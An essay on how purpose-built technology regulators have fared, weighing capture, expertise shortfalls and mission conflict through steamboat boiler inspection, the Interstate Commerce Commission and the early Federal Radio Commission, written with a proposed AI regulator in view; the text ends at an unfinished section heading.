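# How purpose-built regulators for new technologies have fared

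## What a purpose-built regulator is and how to judge one

A purpose-built regulator is a public body that a government creates to regulate one technology or the industry built on it. The classic American case is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to control railroad rates. Others have overseen steamboat boilers, radio, airlines, atomic energy and, in Britain, research on human embryos. Over the past decade or so, scholars, company executives and legislators have proposed one for artificial intelligence, and much of the evidence about how well it would work comes from the record of these older agencies.

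It is somewhat unclear which agencies belong in this category. In *Structuring Techlaw*, the legal scholars Crootof and Ard define technology as any combination of tools, machines, products, processes and techniques that extends human capability. By that definition, almost every agency regulates technology. A purpose-built regulator is one created to deal with a specific technology that already existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency doesn't qualify because it deals with pollution, a kind of harm that thousands of technologies can cause.

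### The alternatives

Existing law applies to a new technology even if the government creates no agency for it. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, pointed out that all conduct is subject to law, so killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Fraud, negligence and contract law also apply to a new machine from the day it goes on sale. Some writers would rely mostly on these existing laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law should not try to keep up with technology at all, because people forecast technology badly and early statutes often bring biased enforcement and favors to industry.

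Tom Wheeler takes a middle position in Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI*, arguing that governments should regulate a technology's effects on people and not the technology itself. He says governments regulated railroad rates and worker safety but left tracks and switches to the railroads. That history is doubtful, because *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), a search across US federal agencies, singles out a Federal Railroad Administration rule on how to install, inspect and repair signals and train control devices. Wheeler's principle also does not settle whether a technology should have its own agency, since a commission could control only railroad rates and still be dedicated to railroads. He opposes a single AI agency on the separate ground that the uses of AI will spread too widely for one body to oversee.

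Courts can also control risk through liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay a victim who sues after the event, whereas a regulator mostly acts beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that bear on the choice between them: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits a rich firm that understands its own machine better than any official does, but it is a poor fit for a firm whose worst accident would cost more than the firm is worth, because bankruptcy caps its losses. Shavell later found, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), that using both is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator misjudges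 some risks, the courts miss some culprits, and each partly makes up for the other's errors.

Americans relied mainly on courts until the end of the nineteenth century. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that this system broke down because large companies could buy, intimidate or outlast it. They cite estimates that the family of a worker killed on the job received eight months' wages on average, and nothing in about 40 percent of cases. They reason that liability judgments are rare and very large, so a company has a strong incentive to spend money avoiding one. A regulator who requires a modest precaution from everyone gives each firm less reason to cheat. Much of their evidence of outright bribery comes from muckraking journalists, who were looking for corruption, but the compensation figures do not depend on that evidence.

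In a later paper, *Efficient Regulation*, Shleifer (2010) argues that even honest courts are slow, expensive and unpredictable enough to make regulation attractive. He concedes that regulators often have far deeper problems than courts do. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* replies that interested parties can subvert either institution, so neither is better in general, and which is better depends on the details of the particular regulation. That seems right, and it is a good reason to look at particular agencies.

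An industry can also regulate itself. Trade associations and insurers can write safety standards, and firms can put those standards into their contracts. Shleifer sees competition as the weak point. A firm that is short of capital and has rivals who skimp on precautions will be tempted to skimp too, and if it does, someone still has to take it to court.

Finally, a legislature can make an existing agency responsible for the new technology. This provides staff and legal powers immediately, but the agency may give the new subject far less attention than its old one. This option differs less from creating a new agency than it seems to. In *Paths to an AI Agency*, a short course project covering thirteen US cases, Kelly found that "new" agencies usually consist of older government units under a new name.

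### The tools

Regulators do two different jobs, economic regulation and safety regulation. Economic regulation controls prices, routes, services or entry to a market. Its usual justification is market power, as when only one railroad serves a town and no competitor will hold down the fare. Safety regulation deals with harm to people who cannot see a danger or never agreed to bear it. Economists usually class it as "social regulation," together with environmental rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, has sorted the instruments of government regulation into 36 forms, but most of what follows involves only a handful.

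Inspection is the oldest and simplest regulatory tool. An official examines the boiler, aircraft or plant before it goes into use or at intervals afterward. Sometimes the regulator lets the firm or a private body do some of the checks, which is called delegation.

Inspectors look for whatever the standards require. A means-based standard prescribes how something must be built, such as the thickness of a boiler plate. A performance standard prescribes the result, such as the pressure the boiler must withstand, and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. The GW center warns that the maker has no real choice if only one technology can meet a performance standard.

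Under licensing, an activity may not begin until the regulator has approved it. This is much stricter than requiring notice. A US company that wants to make certain new chemicals must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days ahead, whereas the maker of certain medical devices must wait for the Food and Drug Administration to judge them safe and effective. In a recall, the regulator orders or presses a maker to repair or take back products already in use, which helps only if the products can be found and the damage is not yet done.

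Economic regulation controls prices and who may enter a market. A common method of price control lets a company charge enough to earn a "reasonable" return on its capital. As the GW center explains, this rewards the company for using too much capital and gives it little reason to cut costs, since regulators will lower the permitted prices when costs fall. Limits on entry sometimes have a physical reason, as when two radio stations cannot share a frequency. But any barrier to entry also protects incumbents, the firms already in the market.

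The two kinds of regulation therefore overlap. A license that exists purely for safety still keeps some competitors out, and a large firm can usually bear the cost of applying more easily than a small one.

### The independent commission

Many purpose-built regulators in the United States have been independent commissions, which are multi-member agencies whose members the president could generally remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty. That protection held until June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The commission, with its fixed seven-year terms, had been an influential model for such agencies, according to *The FTC as an Independent Agency* (Kovacic and Winerman, 2015).

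The term "independent" is ambiguous. Officials also use it for any agency outside a cabinet department, and the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2017) notes that some of those agencies follow the president's policies closely while some bodies inside departments do not. The usual contrast is with an agency like the Environmental Protection Agency, whose single head the president can dismiss at will.

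*Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) says Congress originally wanted commissions to provide expertise, insulation from party politics and, in some cases, deliberation among the members. According to a memo for the Constitutional Accountability Center (2025), having several members makes them debate each question, a required balance between the parties stops either from dominating, and fixed terms help policy continue when the president changes. Early commissioners were seldom specialists in the industry they regulated, and Congress expected them to gain expertise over years in the job. Feinstein and Zaring find that the ordinary members of commissions have since lost much of their influence. The design is also aimed at pressure from the White House and the parties, and does little about pressure from the regulated firms.

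### Four troubles and their signs

Regulatory capture is the most famous complaint against such agencies. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define it as regulation that consistently serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's own efforts. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move.

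Firms' support for a rule does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of US limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but rules also survive through inertia, because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public supports them. Another economist, Roger Noll, saw a deeper problem. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

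The sign to look for is a run of decisions that favor the industry over the agency's stated purpose, together with letters, testimony or meetings in which the industry sought them. Capture need not mean more rules, either. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits without wiping them out. Their tests are demanding, and they admit that asking for proof of intent may miss real cases. That is a fair price, given how freely people make the charge, though it does mean that a verdict of "not proven" should reassure nobody very much. (Some of the first scholars to write about capture had the Interstate Commerce Commission in mind.)

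A regulator has an expertise shortfall when it lacks the staff or knowledge to judge a technology without relying on the firms it regulates. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, argues that success in regulating innovation depends above all on skilled people. Anderson-Samways and colleagues measured expertise by the share of an agency's employees who hold a doctorate. Among the agencies they could score, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was at the 88th percentile and the Federal Communications Commission at the 89th. This measure is convenient but crude, because it counts doctorates in any subject, and they had no figure for the Federal Aviation Administration. Where records exist, a better sign is whether the agency's own staff could check a firm's calculations or had to accept them. Delegation alone doesn't prove a shortfall, because an agency may delegate work to save money or time even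 when its own staff could do it.

Mission conflict is a clash between duties given to one agency, most often promoting an industry and policing its safety. Officials who promote an industry because a statute requires it are doing what the legislature asked, so mission conflict is different from capture, though people often confuse the two. An evaluator can start with the statute, which will list both duties, but this shows only that a conflict could arise. Evidence that it did would be a documented case of officials delaying, weakening or dropping a safety measure to help the industry grow.

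Dissolution is the easiest trouble to observe, because it has a date, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. A legislature may repeal an agency's statute, merge the agency into another or split it up. An agency may also end through a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless it is renewed. What a dissolution means depends on what happened to the agency's duties. The Atomic Energy Commission no longer exists, but reactor licensing passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another agency may close because the problem has gone away, which would be a kind of success. Survival is just as ambiguous, since a useless agency can last a long time if nobody makes the effort to abolish it.

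### What success would look like

A successful regulator might reduce deaths, lower prices, build well-founded public trust in the technology, or let a useful industry grow without needless delay. No agency should expect to do all of these at once. A long safety review may save lives but also keep a life-saving product off the market. Harm from delay is also harder to measure than harm from a crash, because nobody can list the people a delayed invention would have helped. Public trust is hard to use as a measure too, since an agency that does nothing may reassure the public as much as one that does its job.

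One edition of the Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the United States Government* estimated that environmental, health and safety rules, taken together, had brought benefits significantly greater than the cost of complying with them. The office called its figures very rough, especially for benefits, and some came from agencies valuing their own rules. A combined total is also little help in judging any single agency.

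A regulator's effect is hard to measure because there is rarely a comparison case. No country was identical to the United States except for lacking an Interstate Commerce Commission. Comparing the years before and after an agency's creation is unreliable. Kelly found that agencies often follow a crisis. After an unusually bad run of accidents, the next few years will probably look better whatever the government does. Technology also improves in the meantime. A falling death rate is better evidence for a regulator when the drop comes soon after a particular rule takes effect and is largest where the rule applies.

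The choice of cases adds another bias. Disasters produce inquiries, hearings and archives, while an agency that prevents accidents leaves historians little to read. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars know much more about how capture ruins regulation than about when regulation works. Anderson-Samways and colleagues found that researchers studying precedents for AI had mostly picked their case studies by intuition. In their own search, they scored agencies on the number of restrictions imposed, expertise, fines on large companies, and attention to risk and uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with about twice the score of the runner-up, the Federal Reserve, but neither is a purpose-built regulator of a new technology.

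## Steamboats and railways, 1838 to 1995

The steamboat industry was the first in America to get its own federal safety regulator. High-pressure boilers made river travel fast and cheap, but they also burst. In the three decades after the first major explosion, on the *Washington* in 1816, 185 steamboats blew up on western waters and 45 elsewhere in the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed safety laws, but most boats crossed state lines, and federal courts refused to apply Louisiana's law to boats that did.

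In the early 1830s nobody knew for certain why boilers burst, so the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to find out. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water broke down into explosive hydrogen, and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 they gave Congress a draft bill that would have required every boiler to be tested at three times its operating pressure and set a minimum thickness for its plates. Congress left almost all of the draft out of its first law, as the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw (2008) points out in *Administration and “The Democracy”*.

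### The law of 1838

On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, the fastest boat between Cincinnati and St. Louis, exploded just after it left a dock at Cincinnati. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law review note on early safety laws, reports that about 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act ten weeks later.

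The act created no agency. A boat's owner asked a federal district judge to appoint an inspector, who checked the hull once a year and the boilers every six months. The owner paid him five dollars for each inspection. The inspector had to certify that the boilers were fit for use and the lifeboats suitable, but the act defined neither term. The act also sensibly barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from serving as an inspector, but this excluded most people who understood boilers, and the judges knew too little about the subject to choose well among the rest.

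Inspectors therefore competed for fees, and a captain whose route ran through several districts could pick the most lenient inspector. The act relied on the courts for everything else. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a captain or engineer whose carelessness killed someone could face a manslaughter charge. Edmund Burke, the federal commissioner of patents, reported in 1848 that prosecutors had brought only eighteen cases in ten years. Nine ended in conviction, and in six of those the government later remitted some or all of the penalty. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. This is one of the conditions under which Shavell expects liability to fail.

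Congress itself lacked expertise, as its few specific rules showed. It required iron rods or chains to connect the rudder to the wheel, but dropped the requirement in 1843 after finding that they made boats dangerously hard to steer. It also told crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off some explosions.

### The law of 1852

The *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson on July 28, 1852, after racing a rival on the same trip. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least seventy people died. Congress passed a much stricter law thirty-three days later. Only the final vote was hasty, although Lindsey describes the law as a whole that way. Most of its technical provisions came from the Franklin Institute's 1836 bill, and a Senate committee had recommended many of them in 1840.

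The new law required inspectors to fill each boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. This hydrostatic test exposes a weak boiler without causing a steam explosion. The law capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. It also set standards for the quality of the iron and required two safety valves (one of them locked to prevent tampering by crews), fire pumps and life preservers. Pilots and engineers on passenger steamers needed a license, which inspectors could suspend or revoke.

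The president appointed, and the Senate confirmed, nine supervising inspectors, who each ran a district. Local inspectors of hulls and boilers worked under them and received a salary instead of fees. A local board that refused a license had to give its reasons in writing, and the applicant could appeal to the supervising inspector for a fresh decision. The nine supervising inspectors met as a board at least once a year to make rules binding on all districts. They required notices in every stateroom explaining where the life preservers were, set a minimum space for each passenger, and banned inflatable life preservers. Mashaw thinks this board had most of the features of a modern regulatory commission, although the president could presumably dismiss its members at will.

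The board got its expertise from the industry. John Shallcross, its first president, had been a steamboat captain and an inspector for insurers. William Burnett, the supervising inspector for Boston, had invented a boiler safety device and had been acquitted of manslaughter after fifteen passengers drowned during a race. The law disqualified inspectors only from cases in which they had a conflict of interest.

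Most of the evidence suggests that the industry did not capture the steamboat regulators. Eastern owners had fought the law, and the board refused when an engineers' association in Cincinnati asked it to let engineers' societies decide who deserved a license. Owners did win a concession from Congress, which dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The clearest sign of capture concerns the pilots. By Mark Twain's account, nobody could become a pilot unless two licensed pilots signed the application, so once their association had enrolled every licensed pilot on the river, it could stop the training of new ones. The association could thus use a safety license to protect existing pilots, though Twain's account is a memoir and may not be fully reliable.

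Expertise from above could also cause trouble. *The Practical Engineers’ Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the fight over Evans's patent safety guard, which the Treasury introduced on the rivers and working engineers opposed. Bernhardt treats the episode as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

### Whether the 1852 law saved lives

The board counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. The first number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors found. Even if the true earlier total was only half of 1,571, deaths fell by more than half while traffic grew, though the two totals may not cover the same waters.

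Better figures come from Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, who rebuilt the record of boiler explosions on the western rivers and divided it by the distance that passengers and crew traveled. Averaging their yearly rates over the five years on either side of each act gives this:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
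|---|---|---|
| 1833–1837 | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–1843 | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–1852 | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–1857 | 2.4 | 19 |

Hardly anyone thinks the 1838 act worked, although deaths fell by more than half after it passed. Boilers were getting safer anyway, as mechanics improved them and fewer boats had many part-owners with little reason to supervise the crew. Langlois and colleagues therefore compared each year with the long-run trend, allowing for the age and crowding of the fleet. They found no effect from the 1838 act. After 1852, by one of their main estimates, explosions were about 65 percent below the trend. This effect disappeared when they tested false starting dates of 1848 and 1850.

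That is good evidence that the law helped, but the benefit shrank with time. Langlois and colleagues calculate that if the old trend had continued, 1853 would have had more than four times as many explosions per mile as it did, and 1860 fewer than twice as many. The law seems to have sped up improvements that would mostly have come anyway. Other changes may also deserve some of the credit. A new pump that kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat was docked spread just before 1852, and in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of the patent commissioner's report, which explained the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than federal rules did.

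They were answering the historian John G. Burke, who in 1966 described enlightened regulation replacing a failed free market. Mashaw also views the 1852 law favorably, but for a different reason. Because it was technically cruder than the French rules of 1823, he credits its success to permanent inspectors with power to license and to fill gaps in the statute. Langlois and colleagues give more credit to the hydrostatic test. The inspectors and the test were introduced together, so we can't tell from the figures which mattered more.

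Lindsey's reading is much less favorable. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey argues that the 1852 law made steamboats safer but had a critical weakness, the lack of a central regulatory body, and uses the *Sultana* as proof. The boat left Vicksburg in April 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps. A boilermaker had first refused to patch its damaged boiler without more extensive repairs, then patched it anyway. The boiler exploded near Memphis on April 27, probably killing more than 1,700 people in the deadliest maritime disaster in American history.

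The board of nine was a central body. It had no permanent head and met only occasionally, but it made national rules and its members heard appeals. The *Sultana* is also a poor test of the board, because the 1852 law already required inspectors to certify how many passengers a boat could carry, and corrupt officers and contractors overloaded the boat while moving troops at the end of a war. Lindsey concedes that by then illegal acts caused more of the accidents than weak laws did. The book cited in the note for its general claim that accidents continued after 1852 was published in 1846, so it cannot support that claim.

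Still, Lindsey has a point about uneven enforcement, and Mashaw provides some of the best evidence for it. The board complained in 1853 that districts were licensing pilots by different standards. In 1860 the Treasury passed on complaints of unequal and lax enforcement, which the board dismissed based on its own investigation. The board also gave local inspectors almost no guidance on how to run a hearing. Ferries, tugs and freight boats remained under the useless 1838 law, and Congress ignored the board's requests to bring them under the 1852 law. So the 1852 law was an early success with real gaps, and Congress was responsible for the largest of them.

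### The national service, 1871 to 1946

In 1871 Congress reorganized the system as a national Steamboat Inspection Service, a name that historians also use for the body of 1852. A supervising inspector general now oversaw the board. Congress extended the license requirement from pilots and engineers to captains and mates, set uniform qualifications for inspectors, and updated the boiler standards. Lindsey claims that steamboat safety never again needed massive reform once this central agency was in place.

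The *General Slocum* disaster happened even though the necessary safety rules and a national agency to enforce them were already in place. On June 15, 1904, the excursion steamer caught fire in New York's East River while carrying a church outing, mostly women and children. The fire hoses burst, the life preservers fell apart, and about a thousand people died. A federal inspector had passed the ship a few weeks earlier, certifying equipment that did not work. Critics had complained of the same kind of perfunctory inspection in the 1840s. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed senior inspectors in the district, and a court sent the captain to prison.

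Congress merged the service with the Bureau of Navigation in 1932, and the Coast Guard took over its duties temporarily during the Second World War and permanently in 1946. Eighty years later, the Coast Guard still inspects vessels and licenses their officers.

### A commission for the railroads

The steamboat board predated the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which is the conventional starting point of federal administrative law, as *Federal Administration and Administrative Law in the Gilded Age* (Mashaw, 2010) notes. The board also helped make possible the commission that the act created. In 1874 a Senate committee investigating railroad rates cited the steamboat laws as proof that Congress could regulate interstate transport.

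Complaints against railroads were mainly economic. Railroads often charged more for a short trip to a town with no other railroad than for a longer trip on the same line to a city with several. They gave large shippers secret rebates, and competing lines formed pools to share traffic or revenue. As with boilers, the states acted first, trying to control rates until the Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that they could not regulate shipments across state lines. That January the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce had already recommended a national commission and called publicity the best remedy for unjust discrimination.

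The 1887 act required "reasonable and just" rates, made railroads publish them, and banned pools, rebates and charging more for a shorter haul than for a longer one. It created the Interstate Commerce Commission, with five members serving six-year terms, to enforce these rules. But the act did not say that the commission could set rates, and a railroad had to obey the commission's orders only when a court told it to.

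On April 23, 1887, a month after President Cleveland announced its members, the commission used its discretion to suspend the short-haul rule for the transcontinental lines, according to The Railway Age's handbook on the new law. It explained that it had not yet heard lawyers argue the point and wanted to disturb business as little as possible. The commission refused several other petitions at about the same time and severely admonished the railroads, which suggests that the industry had not immediately captured it.

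### The Olney letter

The courts soon weakened the commission. Judges heard evidence afresh and gave little weight to its findings. In January 1892 the Supreme Court let a Chicago grain dealer refuse to tell a grand jury whether railroads had given him rebates.

That December Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, was considering whether to seek the commission's abolition. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became attorney general of the United States a few months later, advised him to use the commission rather than attack it. Olney wrote that an attack would probably fail and might provoke Congress into giving the commission the powers it lacked. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he argued, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal." He expected it to lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged, and so become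 "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people."

Olney's letter is excellent evidence of what one well-placed lawyer hoped for, and of the intent that Carpenter and Moss look for. It does not show that the commission had done what the railroads wanted, though people often quote it as proof of capture. Olney was calm mainly because judges had weakened the agency, which is a different problem from capture, and his remark about its later sympathies was a prediction.

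The courts continued to side with the railroads for the next few years. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the commission could declare a rate unreasonable but could not set a replacement. In another case that year it allowed competition to justify a higher charge for a shorter haul, which made the rule against such charges largely ineffective. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, writing that the commission could no longer do anything effective.

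### From railroads to trucks

Congress rebuilt the commission in stages. The Elkins Act of 1903 imposed heavy fines for rebates, and railroads supported it because they were tired of paying rebates. They were less happy with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let the commission inspect the railroads' books and set maximum rates that took effect unless a court intervened. A standard bookkeeping system let the commission's staff compare costs between railroads. In 1910 Congress gave the commission authority over telephones, which it held until 1934.

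Once the commission had real power, it at first behaved very differently from what Olney had forecast. In 1911 it refused the eastern and western railroads' requests for general rate increases, and the railroads later blamed such refusals for leaving them short of capital.

The commission also became a safety regulator, a role in which it is much less famous than in rate regulation but did better. In 1893 Congress required automatic couplers and power brakes on trains, and in 1911 it created a federal inspection system for locomotive boilers, which the commission oversaw. In *Running Out of Steam*, Aldrich (2007) finds that the inspectors sharply reduced defects in locomotives through the 1920s, largely by persuading railroads that compliance was in their interest. His model for 1923 to 1932 suggests that the gains were expensive, and they stopped after 1932.

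The Transportation Act of 1920 changed the commission's purpose. Congress had just returned the railroads to their owners after wartime federal control, and worried that they would fail. It told the commission to set rates that would earn the railroads as a group a fair return, and gave it control over mergers, new lines and the closing of old ones. It also let the commission set minimum rates, so the commission could forbid a railroad to cut its prices. The act created a mission conflict by making an agency that had begun by protecting shippers responsible for the industry's income as well.

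By the 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railroads. The railroads, the commission and many established trucking firms all wanted trucks regulated. The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 gave existing firms permits for the routes they already served. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and the incumbents could argue at the hearing that it did not. The law also covered safety matters such as drivers' hours, but safety does not explain why a well-run new firm had to prove public need. The evidence of capture is much stronger here than in 1892, because the rules restricted competition, the protected firms had sought them, and the commission defended them for decades.

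Even so, the later commission protected each group of carriers from the others, at the expense of shippers and often of the most efficient carrier, so "captured by the railroads" describes it poorly. In the early 1960s the Southern Railway wanted to cut its grain rates by more than half because it had built large aluminum cars that carried grain cheaply. Barge lines and other competitors objected, and the railroad spent about four years before the commission and the courts to get its lower rates. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington had concluded that the commission was too closely attached to the railroads, but by 1970 the largest railroad, the Penn Central, was bankrupt.

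### Abolition

Congress took away most of the commission's economic powers before abolishing it. In 1980, the Staggers Rail Act let railroads set most of their own rates, and the Motor Carrier Act made it far easier to start a trucking company. Freight rates fell in the following years, which suggests the old controls had been keeping many prices up. Congress had already moved railroad safety regulation to the new Department of Transportation in 1967.

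In December 1995 President Clinton signed the law that abolished the commission, which closed at the turn of the year after almost 109 years. By then Congress had decided that competition could replace most of the commission's economic regulation. A much smaller Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties, including disputes over rates for shippers served by only one railroad. Such shippers had been among the first to ask for a commission.

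## Radio and the telephone, 1910 to 1984

Radio's distinctive problem is interference. If two nearby stations broadcast on the same frequency, a receiver picks up both. If their frequencies differ slightly, the listener also hears a steady whistle, which can spoil reception well beyond the area where either station comes in clearly. A station owner with good equipment could therefore ruin someone else's service.

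Until 1912 anyone in the United States could transmit on any wavelength. That year Congress made it a misdemeanor to transmit without a license from the secretary of commerce. *Building the Broadcast Band* (White 2008) points out that the act was fairly liberal, since some people, particularly in the Navy, wanted to nationalize radio. Congress had ships and telegraph operators in mind, and it gave the secretary no clear power to turn applicants away.

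Public broadcasting grew quickly after KDKA, a Westinghouse station in Pittsburgh, went on the air in November 1920. The Commerce Department at first put all entertainment on a single wavelength, and the number of stations authorized to use it rose from 65 to 524 in the year to March 1923. Around New York, ten stations had to negotiate how to divide up the hours. When talks failed, two stations would sometimes broadcast over each other until the public complained. The equipment was also crude. White quotes a memoir from a Louisville station whose inspector marked the right setting on the tuning disk in pencil, which a janitor could rub off.

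Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, opened more frequencies and assigned stations to them, but two court rulings undid this, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* explains. In 1923 an appeals court held that the secretary had to license anyone who met the act's requirements. Then Zenith, a radio manufacturer unhappy with its two hours of airtime a week, moved its station to a frequency reserved for Canada. A federal court in Illinois ruled in 1926 that the secretary could not impose conditions beyond those in the act, so he could not hold Zenith to a frequency or a schedule. The Justice Department agreed, and Hoover stopped trying to enforce assignments. *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991) reports that about 200 new stations then started up and total broadcasting power rose by 75 percent.

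The economist Thomas Hazlett suspects that Hoover let this happen on purpose. Hoover had wanted a stronger law for years and did not appeal the ruling. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's book *The Political Spectrum* quotes Hoover's memoirs, in which he complained that the success of the voluntary system had made legislation harder to get. This evidence is suggestive, but Hoover also had two court rulings and a legal opinion against him.

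In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created the Federal Radio Commission. Its five members, each from a different region, could grant or refuse licenses as the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" required, and could set each station's frequency, power and hours. A license lasted three years at most and gave its holder no ownership of the frequency. Congress expected the commission to bring order to radio within a year and then do little except hear appeals.

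### A commission without a staff

The commission began with no appropriation, so its members did their own clerical work, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*. The Senate confirmed only three of the five nominees in the first year. John Dillon and the chairman, Admiral William Bullard, died in the fall of 1927, and a third member resigned. The Federal Radio Commission's *Second Annual Report* (1928) states that for several months Judge Eugene Sykes was the only living member the Senate had confirmed.

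The commission had no legal division until June 1928 and no regular engineering division until August. It borrowed engineers from the Bureau of Standards, the Army and the Navy. At the end of September, it employed 57 people to oversee about 700 broadcasters, as well as ships, amateurs and transoceanic telegraph stations.

The commission was severely short of expertise, although much of the help it borrowed came from other parts of the government, not from the industry. Its lawyers and commissioners had closer ties to the industry. Louis Caldwell, the first general counsel, had represented several stations at the commission two months before his appointment. Henry Bellows, the member who resigned, was the broadcasters' chief lobbyist by 1931.

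### The reallocation of 1928

The broadcast band had 96 channels, and the commission left six of them to Canada. In June 1927, the commission's first reshuffle spread out the stations in the big cities but still left too many on the same channels, and the resulting whistles ruined reception in the countryside.

In March 1928 Congress made the commission's job harder by passing the Davis amendment. It required the commission to give each of its five zones an equal share of licenses, channels, power and broadcasting hours, and to divide each zone's share among its states by population. Equal power could not provide equal service because the zones ranged from about 129,000 square miles in the Northeast to nearly 1.8 million in the West.

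That spring a group of engineers proposed giving each of 50 channels to one powerful station and having weaker stations share the rest. The broadcasters' and manufacturers' associations asked the commission to change as little as possible. In May the commission ordered 164 stations, 91 of them in the Midwest, to show that they served the public interest. After two weeks of hearings in July, 81 received no penalty and 62 closed, more than half of them because their owners had defaulted or given up their licenses. The rest had their transmitting power reduced, went on probation or merged.

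The commission issued its plan, General Order 40, on August 30. It set aside 40 "cleared" channels, eight for each zone, for powerful stations that rural listeners could hear at a distance. Another 35 went to regional stations of up to 1,000 watts, with two or three normally sharing each channel. Smaller stations and a few special cases got the remaining 15. The commission announced specific assignments in September, and stations were to switch to them on November 11. The commission's chairman, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan because he thought that Congress had wanted gradual change and that some stations were getting too much power.

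The plan worked fairly well technically. The commission expected it to allow excellent reception on 80 percent of the channels, and the basic division into clear, regional and local channels lasted more than six decades.

### Who got the good channels

Commercial networks benefited most. McChesney reports that 37 of the 40 clear-channel stations came to belong to NBC or CBS or carry their programs. By 1931 the two networks accounted for nearly 70 percent of American broadcasting, measured by hours and power. The number of college stations fell from about 100 in 1927 to less than half that by 1930, and by 1934 nonprofit stations of all kinds had 2 percent of broadcast time.

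Licenses ran for only three months at a time, and anyone could challenge a station for its frequency. The commission usually made the rivals share the frequency and gave most of the hours to the one it preferred. A college station that lost hours and power found it harder to raise money, which made it look weaker at the next challenge. The commission therefore did not need to close many college stations outright.

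The commission reasoned that a station funded by advertising had to offer what most listeners wanted. It called stations run by churches, schools and unions "propaganda" stations, though it insisted that the word was not an insult, and advised these groups to seek time on commercial stations instead. Chicago's unions had founded WCFL in 1926 because they saw corporate radio as a threat to workers, according to LAWCHA's *Remembering the Voice of Labor* (2026), an article by labor historians. It was the labor movement's only station, and it spent years fighting the commission and commercial rivals.

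McChesney comes close to describing capture. In his account, three commissioners with close ties to the industry settled the plan in unpublicized meetings with broadcasters and engineers, many of whom worked for broadcasters. The commission did hold a wider hearing in April, but a small committee worked out the assignments over the summer. The commission denied favoring the networks and said that many stations joined one only after getting a good frequency. It cited WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, whose evening power it had quadrupled so that President Coolidge could hear the radio on his summer vacation. The station joined a network soon afterward.

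In September 1928 the commission also tried to limit network programs on the clear channels, but it postponed the rule when listeners protested. It seems likely that the networks won mainly because the commission rewarded expensive equipment and large audiences. In May 1934 the Senate voted 42 to 23 against an amendment that would have reserved a quarter of all channels for nonprofit broadcasters.

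### Mistake, bargain or fear of monopoly

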